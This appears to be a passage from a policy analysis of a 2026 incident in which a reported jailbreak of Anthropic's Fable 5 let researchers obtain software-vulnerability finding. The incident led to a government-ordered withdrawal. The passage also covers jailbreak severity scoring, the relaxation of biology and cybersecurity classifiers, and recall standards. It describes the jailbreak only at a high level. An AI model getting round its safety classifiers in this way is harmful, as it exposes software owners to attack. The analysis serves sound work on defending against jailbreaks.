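| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs less effort and less skill with AI models | Not needed | High, because the prompting was simple |
| Discoverability | The technique is easier to obtain | Not needed | Anywhere from 0 to the maximum |
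| Level | | CJS-0 | Probably High or Critical |

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak provided no capability gain, which makes it CJS-0 regardless of its other features. Under the more pessimistic interpretation, the same event could score three or four levels higher.

It is unclear how the technique would score for discoverability under the draft. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, and as far as is known, Amazon told only Anthropic and the government. But a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the maximum score. A source at Anthropic had called this one relatively simple. The remark was meant to reassure, but it counts against the company here because it suggests that others could easily find the technique.

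The disagreement is mostly about capability gain. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, but this doesn't establish what the technique would have produced on harder targets. A better test would use the technique on software with vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, and it may have checked this, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. The government published no evidence that the technique could do more. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's score better than the government's, though it doesn't fully justify a zero.

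Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer therefore has to redo a rating when the available tools change, much as it has to repeat a capability test when a better scaffold appears.

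The total sets a minimum level. A developer can raise it if it thinks the formula understates the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. This should stop the developer from downplaying a bad result at the last step, but it could still do so at the first step by judging the capability gain to be zero.

### What became of the scale

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring how serious a jailbreak is. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls it strikingly similar to the earlier proposal, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

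The Forum's version uses nearly the same four criteria and scores each from zero to three. It groups the first two as severity and the others as likelihood, and gives the most weight to capability gain. A score of three for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. This criterion partly addresses the problem in June, because it measures how much of the model's full ability the jailbreak releases. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

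A common rating for jailbreaks would help developers decide which to fix first, but it wouldn't by itself establish when a model must be withdrawn. Anthropic promises to start preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. This commits Anthropic to a repair, but the government could still demand a withdrawal over a jailbreak that Anthropic rates at zero.

### Looser safeguards later in the year

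Anthropic's next corrections made Fable 5 less restrictive. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

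Anthropic finished that work on 7 August. With advice from experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and described harmless uses in much more detail. It then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms. It still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists could make little use of it.

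Anthropic blocked 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests with a later version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that this is partly because users can now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. Anthropic thus chose to allow most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained through a jailbreak in June. This suggests that Anthropic never considered that part of the researchers' finding dangerous. It doesn't prove that the government was wrong in June, because by the time of the change defenders had had more time to patch their systems and other models had improved.

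For a hosted model, it is sensible to start with a broad block and narrow it later, because early mistakes then mostly inconvenience people instead of endangering them. Each relaxation adds risk, since a classifier that blocks 85% fewer requests has more ways to miss a dangerous one. A developer should therefore retest the classifier against jailbreaks each time, as it would after updating the model.

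### How the response compared with the 2023 plan

The first step in the 2023 plan was preparation, and Anthropic had prepared in two useful ways. It required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, which lost it some goodwill but allowed it to search for misuse after learning of a jailbreak. It also had fallbacks in place: blocked requests already went to a weaker model, and customers could switch to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 became unavailable.

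Anthropic later relaxed the data retention requirement. With Fable 5.1, it announced a plan to store data on systems that the customer controls. Until that is available, eligible customers can use the model without any retention. Anthropic says the new system will detect misuse as well as the best alternatives. In the meantime, it may have no conversations from those customers to search if somebody reports another jailbreak.

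Anthropic hadn't prepared a way to restrict Fable 5 by user group. The 2023 plan included serving only approved users, and the partial return of Mythos 5 shows how useful this can be. If Anthropic had verified the accounts of at least some Fable 5 customers, it might have kept serving American hospitals and security teams while it negotiated access for everyone else. But collecting proof of nationality from hundreds of millions of people would be intrusive and expensive, and few companies would have expected an order that divided users by nationality.

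Limiting the model's uses might have been easier. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, and on 12 June it could perhaps have done the same for cybersecurity, sending every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until it had a better classifier. This would have annoyed programmers, and Anthropic may not have had a suitable classifier ready. But it would have been a real response to the demand to fix or withdraw the model, and would have let most customers keep most of the model's abilities.

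A friendly tester found the jailbreak within days of release, so monitoring worked in that respect. Analysis went badly because Anthropic, Amazon and the government hadn't agreed on how to assess such a report together, so officials heard about it from Amazon's chief executive and made their decision within about a day. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, let officials test new safeguards, and staff its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in August, argues that people who find jailbreaks still lack safe ways to report them across the industry.

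Three days after release, Anthropic removed both models in less than five hours. Few customers could have come to depend on them by then, but British hospitals were already piloting Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for losing an AI model as they would for other business interruptions.

The decision to shut the models down departed furthest from the plan. O'Brien and colleagues wanted much stronger evidence for a shutdown than for a filter. The government forced a complete shutdown on contested evidence, then accepted a filter as enough to lift the order. Officials would answer that they had asked for a repair first and Anthropic had refused. Because there were no agreed criteria for a recall, neither side could point to a rule the other had broken.

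Recovery also lacked a published standard. CAISI tested the new safeguards, which is the kind of outside check that O'Brien and colleagues had recommended, but nobody had published what the safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic has since described its changes, but the government hasn't explained which of them satisfied it. A company with a model as capable as Mythos 5 therefore still can't tell what would lead to a recall or how to end one. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them as a formal export control, which would apply to every developer.
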